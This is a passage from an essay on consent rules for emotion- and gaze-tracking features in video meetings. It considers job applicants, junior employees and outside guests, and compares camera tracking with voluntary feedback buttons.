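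Feedback also stays private only if nobody can demand it. An employer could tell staff to use such a tool before client calls, or ask to see the summary that Novecs produces after each meeting. Developers can at least consider such uses in advance. *REFLECTing SPERET* (Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues, 2025) includes a questionnaire that asks eye-tracking researchers whether others could use their work in ways they didn't intend. The field's main conference introduced a privacy and ethics statement in 2024, but nobody has studied how it affects researchers' reasoning.

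In the EU, the two tools might also differ in legal status if an employer supplied them. FaceValue uses a model that classifies emotions, so the ban could apply even though only the user sees the result. Novecs is probably outside the ban because it reports visible acts such as smiles and nods.

### Rules for asking permission

Opinion is divided enough to make asking worthwhile. *From Expressions to Impressions* (2025), a research poster on tracking non-verbal cues in video calls, classed 49% of attitudes as neutral, 29% as positive and 24% as negative, with some overlap. Regulators, unions and researchers have suggested or adopted several rules that could apply:

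- The feature is off by default. Murali and colleagues would have the presenter start it, and Park and colleagues want users to be able to opt in or out easily for each situation.
- Everyone whom the software measures must agree first, as with Illinois's written release.
- Refusing has no penalty, as European regulators require before they accept an employee's consent.
- Managers get no individual scores. The European Commission's condition for call-centre training is similar, and California's unions pushed for an outright ban on inferring emotions.
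- The company deletes the data quickly. Illinois allows up to three years, whereas Novecs and FaceValue need their pictures for only a moment.
- The employer consults staff before buying the tool. The GDPR tells organizations to seek the views of the people affected, where appropriate, when they assess high-risk uses of data.

People also need a separate choice for each feature. In *Understanding User Privacy Perceptions in Video Conferencing*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied how people judge particular features in settings such as business meetings and online classes. They conclude that companies could have better matched users' expectations in how they handled some features, including attention tracking. Someone may want a transcript but object to a mood score, and Read AI's opt-out command doesn't let them refuse only the score.

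A long privacy notice is a poor basis for any of these choices. In *Eye-Tracking in Virtual Reality*, Selinger, Altman and Foster recommend "visceral notice", which lets people experience the privacy threat. A meeting tool could do this by showing each person their own live readings for a minute before asking whether to share them. Someone who sees their score fall as they look down at their notes learns more than they would from a paragraph about "engagement analytics".

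### A job applicant

Consent rules protect job applicants least. The employer decides whether to turn the feature on, and an applicant who wants the job will probably agree to it. Even if the employer promises not to penalize a refusal, a rejected applicant can't check whether it kept that promise. Consulting staff doesn't help either, because applicants aren't on the staff.

Deleting the data quickly prevents later misuse, but the employer may already have made its decision. The only rule that clearly works is to withhold individual scores from the people hiring. In an interview, this amounts to a ban, because the employer wants to assess the individual applicant. Gressel, Overdorf and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-Aware Eye Tracking*, consider cases where the risks of eye tracking exceed its benefits, and scoring applicants seems likely to be one.

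An applicant could still choose a private tool such as FaceValue, which seven users found especially helpful in important or task-oriented meetings, including interviews. Such a tool carries much less risk than an employer's score, though it might encourage applicants to spend the interview managing their faces.

### A junior employee

A junior employee can refuse safely only if nobody can tell who refused. A rule that one refusal switches the feature off for everyone can expose the person who refused. If the feature works on Monday with nine colleagues and goes off on Tuesday when the junior employee joins them, everyone can guess why. Comparing the two meetings singles out the junior employee in the same way that subtraction revealed one colleague's share of time on screen.

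Requiring everyone's agreement would also make the feature almost unusable in large meetings. If each person independently has a 5% chance of refusing, the chance that everyone agrees is about 60% in a meeting of ten (0.95¹⁰) and about 0.004% in a meeting of 200.

A better rule for large audiences is to leave anyone who refuses out of the average, without listing who is included. This doesn't work for a team of ten, because the noise needed to hide one person makes the average useless. The manager of a small team should therefore get no figure, and anyone who wants feedback on themselves can have it privately.

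Consultation helps because employees can object together, so a manager has no single person to blame. But a majority may approve a tool that one colleague has good reason to avoid, such as an undisclosed eye condition, so individual employees still need their own right to refuse.

### An outside guest

Guests can leave a call more easily than employees can leave a job, but a supplier who leaves a customer's meeting may lose the order. Guests are also not included when the customer consults its staff. Alsakar and colleagues, who studied eye tracking on phones, point out that getting consent from bystanders who come within the camera's view is difficult.

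Video calls make this easier because most participants have their own camera and stream. If each person's computer does the analysis, and only after that person turns it on, the software doesn't measure a guest who does nothing. Local processing then protects the guest better than a notice in the chat. But when several people share a camera in a conference room, the safest choice is to leave the feature off.

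If a guest agrees to tracking, quick deletion matters more to them than to an employee, because after the call they may not know which company holds the data or whom to ask about it. Deleting individual readings when the meeting ends saves them from having to ask the host to do it months later.

### Feedback without a camera

Murali and colleagues suggest that people with privacy concerns may prefer to report their reactions to a presenter themselves rather than have a camera track them. They describe an earlier system in which listeners gave a thumbs up or down on their phones and saw the combined response on a shared screen, which helped them pay attention. In another, students marked the points in an online lecture that had confused them, and instructors found these marks more useful than comments at the end.

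Pressing a button takes effort and can distract both the audience and the presenter. People who are absorbed in a talk, or not listening at all, may forget to do it. A camera could catch a puzzled expression on someone who would never press a button.

A feedback button records only what someone chooses to report. It works equally well for people who look away to think or have nystagmus, and it also suits a team of ten. An employer who has to show that filming faces is necessary should first try the button and see what it misses.
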